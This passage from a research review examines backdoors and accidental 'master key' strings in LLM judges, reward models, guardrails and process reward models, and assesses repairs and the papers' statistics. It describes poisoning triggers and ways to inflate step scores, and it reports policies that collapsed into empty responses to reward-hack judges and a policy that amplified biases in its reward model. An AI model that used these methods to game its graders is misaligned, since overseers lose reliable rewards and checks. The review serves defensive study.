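The researchers put the rare word in different parts of the judge's input, again with full access. The judge gave the top score to 93.75% of answers when the trigger was in the response, 67.5% when it was in the rubric and 60% when it was in the instruction. The response was clearly the most effective place, but the difference between the rubric and the instruction is only six answers out of 80, which could easily be chance. The researchers did not report testing triggers in the reference answer.

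A pointwise judge can learn a plain bonus from all three placements, so the experiment never required it to reverse a preference. The result is therefore not evidence that reversing a preference is harder than learning a bonus.

A trigger in the instruction or rubric raises the score of every answer being compared, which would make the judge useless but wouldn't help any answer beat the others. It could still help an attacker when answers have to reach a fixed passing score, or when the attacker chooses which rubric applies to their own work.

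Comparing a judge's written feedback with its score did not reliably expose the backdoor in a test by Tong and colleagues. The attacker changes only the score, so the judge learns from examples in which a critical review ends in a 5. A larger language model asked to look for such mismatches flagged 26% of the verdicts with the rare-word trigger and 78% of those without a trigger.

### How reliable are these results?

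The unpoisoned judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini only 42.5% of the time, and a judge that always wrote "1" might have done about as well. GPT-4o-mini gave the contestant's answers an average score of roughly 1.6, and no score is below 1, so at least 40% of those answers must have received a 1. The comparison is approximate because the average may come from triggered answers, while the 42.5% figure comes from untriggered ones.

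With such a weak baseline and only 80 prompts, clean accuracy is poor evidence of whether an owner would notice the backdoor. Its sampling error is about 5.5 percentage points. The rise from 42.5% to 45.0% under full access is a difference of two answers, and six of the nine poisoned judges in the table appear more accurate than the clean one. The drops to 23.8% and 25.0% are too large to be sampling error.

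The "before" scores give another measure of noise. For the same trigger, an unpoisoned judge should score the contestant about the same whatever access the attacker will later have, but with the style trigger the average score ranged from 1.55 to 2.38. That 0.83-point spread is almost as large as the 1.01-point gain from the rare word under minimal access, so that gain is weak evidence of a backdoor. A rise from 1.51 to 4.90 is much larger than the spread.

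The paper's reporting also has problems. The main results are described as averages over three random seeds, but every percentage corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 80, which an average of three runs would rarely produce. One row in the results for different poisoning rates is impossible. It gives an average score of 4.43 when 95% of answers scored 5, but the average would be 4.8 even if all the others scored 1.

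### Pairwise judges, guardrails and rerankers

Tong and colleagues trained a pairwise judge on a similar dataset, Preference-Collection, and had it compare the contestant's answers with those of Gemma-9B, a Google language model. With full access and 10% poison, the rare word raised the contestant's win rate from 22.5% to 95%. They also report a win rate of 98.8% with 1% poison.

No other attack worked nearly as well. The rare word changed the win rate from 27.5% to 25% with partial access and from 18.8% to 31.2% with minimal access. The style and sentence-structure triggers lowered the contestant's win rate at every level of access. The successful attack also reduced the judge's clean accuracy from 78.8% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so an owner who tested the judge on ordinary comparisons would probably discard it.

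The guardrail experiment is better evidence of a hidden backdoor. A guardrail is a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe so that a system can block the unsafe ones. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training data for a small guardrail, Llama-3.1-1B-Guard. The share of unsafe prompts it labeled as safe (its attack success rate) rose from 45.0% to 82.9%, while its clean accuracy stayed at 92.7%. The 82.9% figure comes from the paper's table; the abstract gives 89%, and the text also gives 83.9%.

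The starting rate of 45% is surprisingly high for a model with 92.7% accuracy. A guardrail that misses 45% of unsafe prompts can have an overall error rate of 7.3% only if unsafe prompts make up at most 16% of the test. Otherwise, the two figures must come from different sets of prompts, or the trigger must have made even the unpoisoned model miss more unsafe prompts. The backdoor accounts for at most 38 percentage points of the final 82.9%.

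Later work supports the basic result. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted with 1% poisoned data made a safety classifier miss most harmful queries. One test case in *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, is a trigger that makes a model label harmful prompts as safe.

A reranker sorts documents by how well they match a search query. Systems that look up documents before answering a question may use one to decide which documents the language model reads. Tong and colleagues added "cf" to 20,000 of the 200,000 passages used to train a reranker based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. On 6,980 test queries, the poisoned reranker put the attacker's document first 96.9% of the time, versus 0.7% for a clean one. A standard measure of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.226 to 0.205.

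This result comes from thousands of queries, so it has far less sampling error than the tests on 80 prompts. But BERT doesn't write out a verdict, so the reranker is closer to an ordinary reward model than to an LLM judge. A reranker is convenient to attack because anyone who can add a document to the collection can put the trigger in it.

### Models that grade each step

A process reward model reads a problem and a step-by-step solution, and scores each step. Developers use these models to check reasoning, choose the best of several solutions, guide a search for a solution and train policies, according to *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026). *TraceGuard* (2026) proposes step-level checking as a defense against backdoored language models, and trains a verifier to find the step where their reasoning goes wrong. A backdoor in the verifier could disable that defense.

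Many process reward models learn from steps labeled right or wrong. The model outputs a probability p that a step is right, and the loss is −log p for a step labeled right and −log(1 − p) for one labeled wrong. Nothing in this method would obviously prevent a backdoor. An attacker could add a trigger to faulty steps and label them right. A trigger in the problem could also raise the score of every step because, as with a pointwise judge, the loss doesn't compare two responses and so doesn't cancel a bonus they share. Standard tests, which measure how well a model locates errors or ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones, wouldn't reveal such a backdoor unless they happened to include the trigger.

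To choose between solutions, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. *VersaPRM* (2025) describes using the lowest score, the last score or the average. Another common choice is to multiply the scores.

Suppose a solution has four steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, so the third step is probably wrong. An attacker could add a fifth step that contains the trigger and scores 0.99, or put the trigger in the third step and raise its score to 0.99. The table assumes that the trigger affects only the step it is in.

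| Method | Original solution | Triggered step added at the end | Trigger inside the bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.146 | 0.144 | 0.722 |
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.778 | 0.923 |
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The added step doesn't change the minimum and slightly lowers the product, but it determines the last-step score. A correct solution with four steps scored 0.9 each would lose to the faulty one under last-step scoring, 0.9 to 0.99, but win under the other three methods.

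Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, give a general formula for the mean. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and someone adds m steps with an average score of s, the mean changes by

m / (k + m) × (s − r).

In the example, the added step raises the mean by 1/5 × (0.99 − 0.725) = 0.053. An attacker can add more such steps, and eight added steps would bring the faulty solution's mean to just over 0.9, ahead of the correct solution. Limiting the number of steps would help, unless the trigger is inside the bad step. In that case, using the minimum score wouldn't help either, because the trigger raises the only low score.

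Real process reward models usually read all the earlier steps when they score the next one. A trigger in the third step could therefore also raise the fourth step's score, and a trigger in the problem could affect the score of every step.

### Choosing how to combine the scores

The best way to combine step scores depends partly on how the model was trained. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes scores that estimate whether a step is correct from scores that estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Developers can estimate that chance automatically by having a language model complete a partial solution many times and counting how often it succeeds. For models trained on these estimates, the last score already reflects the whole solution, and using it worked significantly better than using the minimum or product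 of all the scores. For models trained on human labels, the minimum and product worked better.

A developer who switched from last-step scoring to multiplying the step scores for security might therefore lose accuracy, though the loss may sometimes be small. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the two methods for choosing among eight solutions and found average accuracies within one percentage point of each other for three language models. *TrajSelector* (2025) instead averages the step scores to pick the best solution.

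Experiments on unpoisoned models offer indirect evidence about how these methods respond to added text. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) searched for 100-token strings that raised the scores of faulty solutions to competition math problems, then tried the strings on eight faulty solutions to new problems. The average score rose from 0.305 to 0.924 for Skywork-1.5B, a small model with last-step scoring, but fell from 0.287 to 0.245 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, for which they used the lowest step score.

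This pattern fits the arithmetic, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method. The two models differ in size and training, and the string came after the solution for Skywork but before it for Qwen. The larger Skywork-7B also used last-step scoring, but its average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377.

Scoring a response by its lowest step score can be exploited without a trigger, because a response that makes no mathematical claims contains no wrong step. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against the Qwen model, the policy learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Its reward reached the maximum of 1.0, and its accuracy fell to zero.

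Any future backdoor experiment that adds a triggered step will also need to add the same step without the trigger as a control, because an extra step can raise the score by itself. Shihab and colleagues added redundant steps, such as restatements of earlier ones, to mathematical solutions and counted how often the score rose by more than 10%. This happened for 47.6% of solutions with the Qwen model and 38.8% with one from DeepSeek, but only 1.9% with one from the RLHFlow project. Without the control, researchers could easily mistake this ordinary inflation for a backdoor.

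Some newer process reward models write out a check of each step, so they are also generative judges. Khalifa, Agarwal and Logeswaran (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained one on 8,000 step labels or 1,000 synthetic examples, about a hundredth of what comparable models needed. Poisoning 1% of 1,000 examples would change only ten, which may be too few if a backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, as the experiments on language models suggest. A few hundred would be a large share of the dataset, which is small enough for its developers to read every example.

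## Do reward models have triggers that nobody planted?

Some reward models have triggers that nobody planted. Widely used LLM judges have given the top score to a response that was only a colon or the word "Solution", although nobody trained them to. Reward models that return only a score have similar weaknesses. A string that earns an undeserved score therefore doesn't prove that someone attacked the model.

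### A training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem by accident. They were training a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge read the question, Qwen2.5-7B's response and a reference answer. It wrote YES, for a reward of 1, if the response matched the reference, and NO, for a reward of 0, if it didn't. Developers use judges like this when a correct answer can take too many forms for a simple program to check.

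During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When given 5,000 new questions, the trained policy answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these empty responses. The training run included a penalty for drifting from the starting model (β = 0.01), but it was too weak to prevent the collapse.

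Zhao and colleagues call such strings master keys. They tested ten of them: a blank space, a period, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each key as the whole response to every question in five benchmarks. GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems) and AIME (competition problems) cover mathematics, while Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover general subjects.

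The false-positive rate is the share of questions on which the judge accepts the key. In the table, "average" is the mean rate across all keys and benchmarks, and "worst" is the highest rate for a single key on a single benchmark. All the scores are from 2025.

| Judge | Average | Worst | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K, and "Solution", AIME |
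| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |

The general-purpose judges made these errors even though they were instructed to write NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete. A small test can easily miss the problem. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, accepted "Solution" on at most 0.6% of the questions in any benchmark, so a tester who tried only that word would have thought the model was safe.

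Text similar in meaning to the known keys can also work. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million sentences, phrases and words for such text. "Let's do this step by step." fooled GPT-4o on 50.0% of the GSM8K questions, while "Solution:" fooled it on 36.6% of them and "The solution" on 7.6%.

### What makes a judge more vulnerable?

Model size has an uneven effect on false positives. Among seven Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest keys, but it was nearly useless as a judge because its verdicts barely agreed with people's. False positives rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

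Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response. If so, a judge should accept more keys on questions it can solve. Several results fit this prediction. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate was 87.6% on school arithmetic and 54.0% on competition problems, and GPT-4o's was 21.5% and 3.6%. Claude 4 Sonnet had the opposite pattern, with 4.7% on arithmetic and 28.2% on competition problems. LLaMA3-8B accepted keys on 82.0% of the competition problems, most of which it presumably couldn't solve. So the explanation may be right for some judges but not all.

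The researchers also tried two changes to how the judge works. In one, the judge reasoned step by step before each verdict, and the researchers took the majority of five verdicts. In the other, they removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. The table gives average false-positive rates.

| Benchmark | 72B, standard | 72B, reasoning and vote | 72B, no question | 7B, standard | 7B, reasoning and vote | 7B, no question |
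|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 34.6% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 34.5% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 23.9% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 81.0% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 51.6% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Reasoning and voting helped the larger model on general subjects but made the smaller one worse on every benchmark. Voting can't be expected to fix an error that a judge makes most of the time. If a judge accepts a key 90% of the time, the majority of five independent verdicts will be to accept it about 99% of the time.

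Removing the question nearly eliminated false positives on mathematics, which supports the idea that the judge was solving the problems. The change helped the larger model much less on NaturalReasoning, where reference answers are often long. A judge may also need the question to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Zhao and colleagues report only false positives for the shorter prompt, so it's unclear how much it reduces ordinary accuracy.

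### Repairing the judge

Zhao and colleagues' main repair was to add counterexamples to a judge's training data. They started with 160,000 graded responses from earlier work, then took three steps:

1. They picked 20,000 of the questions at random and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each.
2. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just announces what the solution will work out, such as the median of some donations.
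3. They labeled all these sentences NO and added them to the original data.

They fine-tuned two models on the combined data and called them Master-RMs. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted the ten keys 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst, although none of the keys was in its training data. It also agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did, so it hadn't learned to reject everything.

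Much of this robustness may come from ordinary training in grading. An earlier judge, built from the same base model but trained on only the original 160,000 examples, already averaged 1.1%, though its worst case was 11.5%. Adding the 20,000 extra examples lowered the average to 0.1% and the worst case to 2.9%.

The test covered only responses that contained nothing but a key. It didn't cover wrong solutions with a persuasive phrase attached, or phrases that close an argument, such as a claim to have checked the answer. Zhao and colleagues mention closing phrases as a subject for future work.

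### Later tests and attacks

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for new keys automatically. They had a judge model predict how a solution might begin, kept the most probable continuations, and extended them one token at a time, up to seven tokens. They then tested which ones changed a verdict from NO to YES. A policy might plausibly write these strings, unlike the gibberish that many automated attacks produce.

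They also retested the original ten keys on newer judges, counting a question as a success if any of the ten worked. Depending on the benchmark, at least one key worked on 79% to 98% of questions for Qwen3-30B, 33% to 99% for Llama-3.3-70B and 42% to 92% for Gemma-3-4B. These rates are higher than Zhao and colleagues' partly because the judge gets ten chances to fail, but they show that the weakness also affects open models newer than those in the first test.

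The new strings were even more effective. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, at least one of them worked on over 90% of questions. Some were ordinary, such as "Okay," which by itself reversed 50% to 87% of correct rejections, depending on the benchmark.

Against Master-RM, the ten original keys worked on at most 0.02% of questions, but the new strings worked on 2% to 10%. Li and colleagues had found these strings using other models, so a search aimed directly at Master-RM might find strings that work more often. In a more realistic test, the researchers added a string to the end of a wrong solution. Master-RM never accepted it, while Omni-Judge, another specialized judge, accepted it 58.1% of the time.

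Repairing a judge can also prevent collapses like the one that started this research. Li and colleagues trained policies with Qwen3-30B as the judge, ten times on each of two benchmarks. In eight of the 20 runs, the policy collapsed into responses that the judge wrongly accepted. After they fine-tuned the judge on strings from their search, none of 20 runs collapsed.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven open judges with 14 strings, each a different type of empty or misleading response. The newest judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted essentially only one of them. A much smaller specialized judge, xVerify-0.5B-I, accepted each one on at most 0.4% of problems. Evidently, a judge doesn't need to be large or new to resist these strings. A limited search found no published retest of later models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the 2025 scores for those companies' models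 may be a poor guide to their current ones.

### Which flaws does a policy find?

A judge can have a flaw that no policy ever exploits, because training rewards only what the policy writes. Lyu and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = (responses per training step) × (share that contain the flawed pattern) × (false-positive rate).

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step, 1% of them are a lone "{", and the judge accepts "{" 63% of the time. The judge then wrongly rewards about 1.6 responses per step (256 × 0.01 × 0.63).

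Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such strings on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 types, and policies trained from this starting point didn't exploit the judge within 300 steps. The researchers therefore added the strings to the policy's earlier fine-tuning data. The policy then exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs. The first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but that flaw also had the highest false-positive rate in only six.

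In Zhao and colleagues' run, nobody added such strings. Their policy was a base model, which may have written phrases like "Thought process:" more often than an instruction-tuned model would. Their judge also accepted these phrases more readily than most judges did.

Master keys also differ from typical planted triggers in their exposure. A policy may write "Thought process:" by chance thousands of times during training, but a rare string that it never writes has zero exposure, even if the judge always accepts it.

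### Phrases that reverse an ordinary reward model

Master keys were first found in judges that write YES or NO, but reward models that return a number can also fail this way. Li and colleagues took strings found with a small Llama judge and tried them on LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter model that scores responses from 1 to 5. LMUnit scored 80.9% of the responses that people had rejected at 4 or higher with the strings, compared with 37.7% without them.

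The earlier example about the Declaration of Independence comes from a larger test in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*. The researchers added a warning to the better response and praise to the worse one, trying up to five pairs of phrases until the ranking reversed. They tested three unpoisoned reward models, including two from the Skywork family that score highly on standard tests, and Rando and Tramèr's backdoored model. The reversal rates cover only comparisons that the model ranked correctly before the phrases were added.

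| Reward model | What was added | Anthropic: accuracy before | Anthropic: reversed | TruthfulQA: accuracy before | TruthfulQA: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama-3.1 8B | Phrases | 61.9% | 36.0% | 28.4% | 85.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | Phrases | 63.8% | 33.1% | 28.4% | 71.9% |
| Beaver 7B | Phrases | 53.0% | 76.0% | 14.4% | 99.4% |
| Backdoored 7B | Phrases | 73.9% | 26.6% | 63.6% | 23.9% |
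| Backdoored 7B | "SUDO" | 73.9% | 92.5% | 63.6% | 96.9% |

Phrases that nobody planted reversed 99.4% of Beaver's correct rankings on TruthfulQA, slightly more than "SUDO" did in the backdoored model. But the TruthfulQA rates can mislead because the unpoisoned models ranked few comparisons correctly. The phrases reversed 85.0% of the larger Skywork model's correct rankings, which is 24% of all comparisons, while the 96.9% that "SUDO" reversed is 62% of all comparisons. Each comparison also allowed only one attempt with "SUDO" but up to five with the phrases.

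The phrases also have meaning, so a reward model trained on human preferences might reasonably give a lower score to a response labeled as potentially harmful. It fails by giving so much weight to an unsupported claim in the text it is grading. Since the researchers always changed both responses, the results don't show whether the warning or the praise had the larger effect.

The learned score adjustment worked better on the phrases than on the planted trigger. On Anthropic's comparisons, it restored only 21.3% of the rankings reversed by "SUDO", but 81.3% and 95.2% of those reversed by phrases in the two Skywork models. A phrase in a response seems to add a bonus or penalty to its score, which a fixed correction can cancel. The correction doesn't fully generalize, though. In the Llama-based Skywork model, it restored 68.7% of the rankings reversed by phrases that weren't used to train it.

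### A bias that comes with better answers

Reward models can also learn to prefer an irrelevant feature from honest labels if that feature keeps appearing in the better response. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies cases where the policy causes this pattern through the responses it writes for annotators to compare.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to behave in two ways when a prompt contained the common phrase "can you". It was meant to give a good answer that mentioned "AI" about half the time, and a poor answer that didn't mention it the rest of the time. GPT-4.1, standing in for human annotators, ranked four responses to each prompt by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst were paired as a comparison. "AI" appeared only in the preferred response in 41.2% of the comparisons and only in the rejected one in 0.12%. GPT-4.1 didn't favor the word itself,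 since it usually chose the response without "AI" when two responses had similar content. A survey of human annotators gave similar figures, 36.1% and 1.3%.

The reward model trained on these comparisons learned to favor the word. When two responses had similar content, it preferred the one with "AI" 76.9% of the time, by an average of 0.61 points. In the Bradley-Terry model, that lead gives a 65% chance of winning. This result complicates the earlier argument that correct labels teach very little about a trigger, because that argument was about a reward model that could already measure quality. This model was still learning to measure it, and "AI" was a convenient sign of a good answer.

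Training the policy against this reward model raised the share of its responses mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%. The starting rates with and without "can you" imply that only about a quarter of the test prompts contained the phrase, so the bias must have spread to prompts without it. The same method amplified nine other biases, including sexism, praise for Coca-Cola and talk of self-preservation, when the researchers sampled up to 16 responses and kept the highest-scoring one.

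The reward model doesn't have to be biased toward "AI". Hahm and colleagues repeated the sampling test with four independent reward models that slightly or strongly preferred text without "AI" when the content was similar. Responses with "AI" still became more common because, in this policy, they were better. The phrase "can you" wasn't necessary either. For a policy that linked "AI" to quality on every prompt, keeping the best of 16 responses raised the share with "AI" from 45.4% to 97.2%.

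In a mixed dataset, bias appeared when 5% of the comparisons had "AI" only in the preferred response. Most repairs that limited the bias also limited the improvement in quality. With two specialized reward models, the share of responses mentioning "AI" peaked at 59% and 67%, but the policies beat their starting point only 64% and 70% of the time. With another reward model, the share reached 100%, and the policy beat its starting point more than 90% of the time.

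The researchers deliberately built a policy whose good answers contained "AI", so the flaw in this experiment was not an accident. It was not a typical planted trigger either, because nobody falsified a label or tampered with the reward model. Hahm and colleagues say it is still unknown whether ordinary training ever produces a policy like theirs. Milder versions seem plausible, since their policy needed only a small difference in quality to amplify the bias.

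### Can behavior alone tell planted and unplanted triggers apart?

The table compares typical cases. Alignment tampering falls between the columns, and an attacker could deliberately make a planted trigger resemble an accident.

| | Planted trigger | Unplanted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | An attacker's examples or labels | Ordinary training |
| Secrecy | The attacker knows it and can choose something nobody will guess | Nobody knows it at first, and anyone may find it |
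| Spread across models | Usually only models trained on the poisoned data | Often many models, at different strengths |
| Discoverability | Hard to find if the string is rare | Easier, because policies may write it during training |
| Repair | Remove the poisoned examples and retrain, if the owner can identify them | Add counterexamples, though new variants may still work |

A reward model's scores can't show with certainty whether someone planted a trigger, because a model trained on poisoned data could give every input the same score as a model trained on clean data. The scores can still make one explanation more likely.

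A good first step in finding out whether somebody planted a string is to test it on related models. "SUDO" had almost no effect on Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned model, while "Thought process:" fooled judges from several companies. If a string works on only one model, that is some evidence that it was planted. But accidental flaws can also be specific to one model. Lyu and colleagues found that a judge called R1-Distill-Verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from did so on only 13%. The fine-tuning made the judge more accurate overall and, apparently by accident, far more vulnerable to this string. A planted trigger could also appear in many models if their developers downloaded the same poisoned dataset.

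How the tester found the string also matters. Someone who tries millions of strings will probably find a few that fool even a clean model. If an informant supplies one strange string in advance and it works immediately, chance is a much less likely explanation. An attacker could avoid suspicion by using a known master key as the trigger. If a judge accepts "Thought process:" 80% of the time, a tester can't tell from that figure whether an attacker raised it from 40%.

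The training data is better evidence. An owner who has it can find every example containing the suspected trigger, check whether the labels favor the trigger more than the quality of the responses justifies, and retrain without those examples. If the effect disappears, the examples probably caused it. That wouldn't prove that anyone planted the trigger, since the comparisons that taught Hahm and colleagues' reward model to favor "AI" all had honest labels.

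## Does the backdoor survive retraining, weight averaging and ensembling?

An owner who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger can train the model further on clean data, average its weights with another model's, or have several models score each response. Whether the backdoor survives depends mainly on where the clean data or the other models come from. Tong and colleagues tried the first two methods on their backdoored judges. Both nearly eliminated undeserved top scores, but other measurements suggest part of the backdoor remained. A limited search found no test of any of the three on an ordinary reward model with a planted trigger, so most of the evidence comes from judges, classifiers (networks that sort inputs into categories), and reward models trained on random labeling errors.

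### Further training on clean data

In the toy model, comparisons without the trigger don't change the weights b and c, so a trigger bonus of, say, 4.9 stays at 4.9 however many clean comparisons the owner adds.

Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each training step, but the effect is tiny. Tong and colleagues trained their judges with a learning rate of 0.00001. At that rate, a common decay setting of 0.01 would shrink each weight by one ten-millionth per step, so halving the bonus would take about seven million steps.

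Retraining works much better for someone who knows the trigger, because they can put it in the worse of two responses and label the other one as preferred. If the responses are two points apart without the trigger, the backdoored model gives the triggered one a 95% chance of winning, so the gradient that lowers the bonus is at 95% of its maximum. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019), which studied image classifiers, calls retraining with the original trigger the optimal defense. Its own method instead reconstructs a range of likely triggers. Tong and colleagues consider such reconstruction unworkable for judges that write text, because existing methods must check the possible outputs one by one. A reward model that returns a single number doesn't have this problem.

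Knowing the trigger also makes it easy to check whether a repair worked. The feature-suppression method in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* likewise needs examples that contain the trigger.

Tong and colleagues tested repairs that don't require knowing the trigger. For answers containing "cf", the table gives the average score and the share of top scores at each of the attacker's three levels of access to the judge's training data. The last column gives the full-access judge's clean accuracy.

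| Repair | Minimal access | Partial access | Full access | Clean accuracy, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned judge, for comparison | 1.31, 0% | 1.35, 0% | 1.51, 0% | 42.5% |
| No repair | 2.33, 1.25% | 2.96, 25.0% | 4.90, 93.8% | 45.0% |
| Five graded examples in the prompt | 3.24, 12.5% | 1.59, 0% | 4.65, 75.0% | 25.0% |
| Further training | 2.46, 2.5% | 1.49, 0% | 2.79, 6.25% | 35.0% |
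| Averaging with another judge | 2.38, 1.25% | 1.60, 0% | 1.62, 0% | 53.8% |

With full access, further training reduced the share of top scores from 93.8% to 6.25%, although the toy model predicts no change. Tong and colleagues attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it trains on new material. In a real network, the weights that detect "cf" also help process other text, so training on ordinary examples changes them too.

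A second possibility is that the clean data contained the trigger. "Cf." is a common abbreviation for "compare", and training on accurate scores for responses that contain it would correct the backdoor directly. Tong and colleagues don't describe the data, training length or learning rate they used for this repair, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. A backdoor triggered by a made-up string that never occurs in clean text might have survived better.

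The backdoor may also have weakened less than the fall to 6.25% suggests. If an unpoisoned judge would give 1% of these answers a 5, then the trigger raised the log-odds of a 5 by 7.3 before the repair and by 1.9 afterwards. On this scale, which the toy model also uses for its scores, about a quarter of the trigger's effect would remain.

The average score also stayed above the unpoisoned judge's 1.51, falling only to 2.79, and the 75 answers that didn't receive a 5 averaged about 2.6. Part of the backdoor may have survived as a smaller bonus. Alternatively, further training may have made the judge score every answer higher, though the partial-access judge's average went back to 1.49, close to its unpoisoned level. The paper doesn't report the retrained judge's average for answers without "cf", which would help distinguish these explanations.

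None of the repairs lowered the minimal-access judge's average score, which fits the earlier doubt about whether the judge had a backdoor.

Putting graded examples in the prompt does not change the judge's weights, and it barely helped the full-access judge. With the pairwise judge, which picks the better of two answers, it raised clean accuracy from 53.8% to 85.0%, but the attacker's model still won 93.8% of its comparisons, down from 95%. An owner who looked only at clean accuracy could be misled into thinking the judge was much better.

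Filtering the trigger out of the inputs didn't look promising either. The ONION filter removes each word in turn and flags it if the text becomes more predictable to a small language model. It flagged 93.75% of answers with the trigger "cf", but also 82.5% of answers without it. The BKI filter flags words that abruptly change the judge's internal activity. It flagged none of the answers with "cf" and 20% of answers without it.

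An attacker can also prepare for retraining by planting the backdoor in the network's lower layers. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) took this approach because it found that ordinary fine-tuning of text classifiers changes mainly the top layers. The attack was less effective on long texts such as full film reviews, unless the trigger appeared about every ten words. It requires control over the weights, so it is available to a publisher of a reward model but not to a dishonest annotator.

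### Averaging the weights of several models

Merging two networks by weight averaging means replacing each weight with the average of the two corresponding weights:

θ = ½ θ_A + ½ θ_B.

Weight averaging requires two networks that started from the same pretrained model, because otherwise the corresponding weights may have unrelated functions. Tong and colleagues averaged a pointwise judge, which rates one answer at a time, with a pairwise judge. Developers already average the two to get one judge with both abilities, so the repair takes almost no extra work.

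For the full-access pointwise judge, merging cut the share of top scores from 93.8% to 0% and lowered the average score to 1.62, about the level of an unpoisoned judge. Clean accuracy rose from 45.0% to 53.8%, a difference of seven answers out of 80.

The success of merging is surprising because both judges were poisoned. Tong and colleagues argue that merging dilutes the backdoor. They add on their poster that training is partly random, so the two judges store the backdoor in different weights and averaging weakens both copies.

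The experiment can't confirm this. The judges shared a base model, Mistral-7B, and a trigger, "cf" at the start of the response, but were trained on different datasets. The pointwise judge learned to write "5" after the trigger, and the pairwise judge learned to write the letter of the triggered answer. The two backdoors may have ended up in different weights mainly because the tasks differed, rather than because of randomness in training. The paper lists the same random seed for both. A better test would merge two pointwise judges trained on the same poisoned examples in different random orders.

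Merging was also much less effective against the backdoor in pairwise comparisons. The attacker's model won 95% of them before merging and 58.8% afterwards, compared with 22.5% under an unpoisoned judge. In log-odds, the trigger's effect shrank from 4.2 to 1.6, so about 38% of it survived. The merged model's clean accuracy was still only 56.2%, close to guessing. The abstract's claim that merging brings the attack success rate "to near 0%" is true only of pointwise grading.

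A remnant of the same relative size might not show up in the pointwise test. If an unpoisoned judge would give a 5 to 1 in 10,000 of these answers, the remnant would raise that to about 1 in 100, and a test of 80 answers would still produce no 5s almost half the time. The backdoor needs a large effect to lift a weak answer to the top score, but a much smaller effect can decide a comparison between two answers.

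### Why averaging removes noise but may keep a trigger

The main study of weight averaging in reward models is about labeling errors. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models to judge summaries and averaged their weights. In one experiment, they swapped a random 25% of the training labels and compared averaging two models' weights with averaging their scores.

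The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the false labels and was more accurate on summaries written by other language models, though the accuracy gain was less than one percentage point in the plotted pair of models. With clean labels, a policy trained against the average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single model 79.4% of the time.

Their explanation uses a simplified network with two layers. The first layer either detects a feature or misses it, and the second layer gives the feature a weight only if the first one detected it. Let p be the probability that a training run learns the feature. Over many runs, the feature's influence is

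- p, when the owner averages the scores
- p × p = p², when the owner averages the weights, because averaging weakens both layers.

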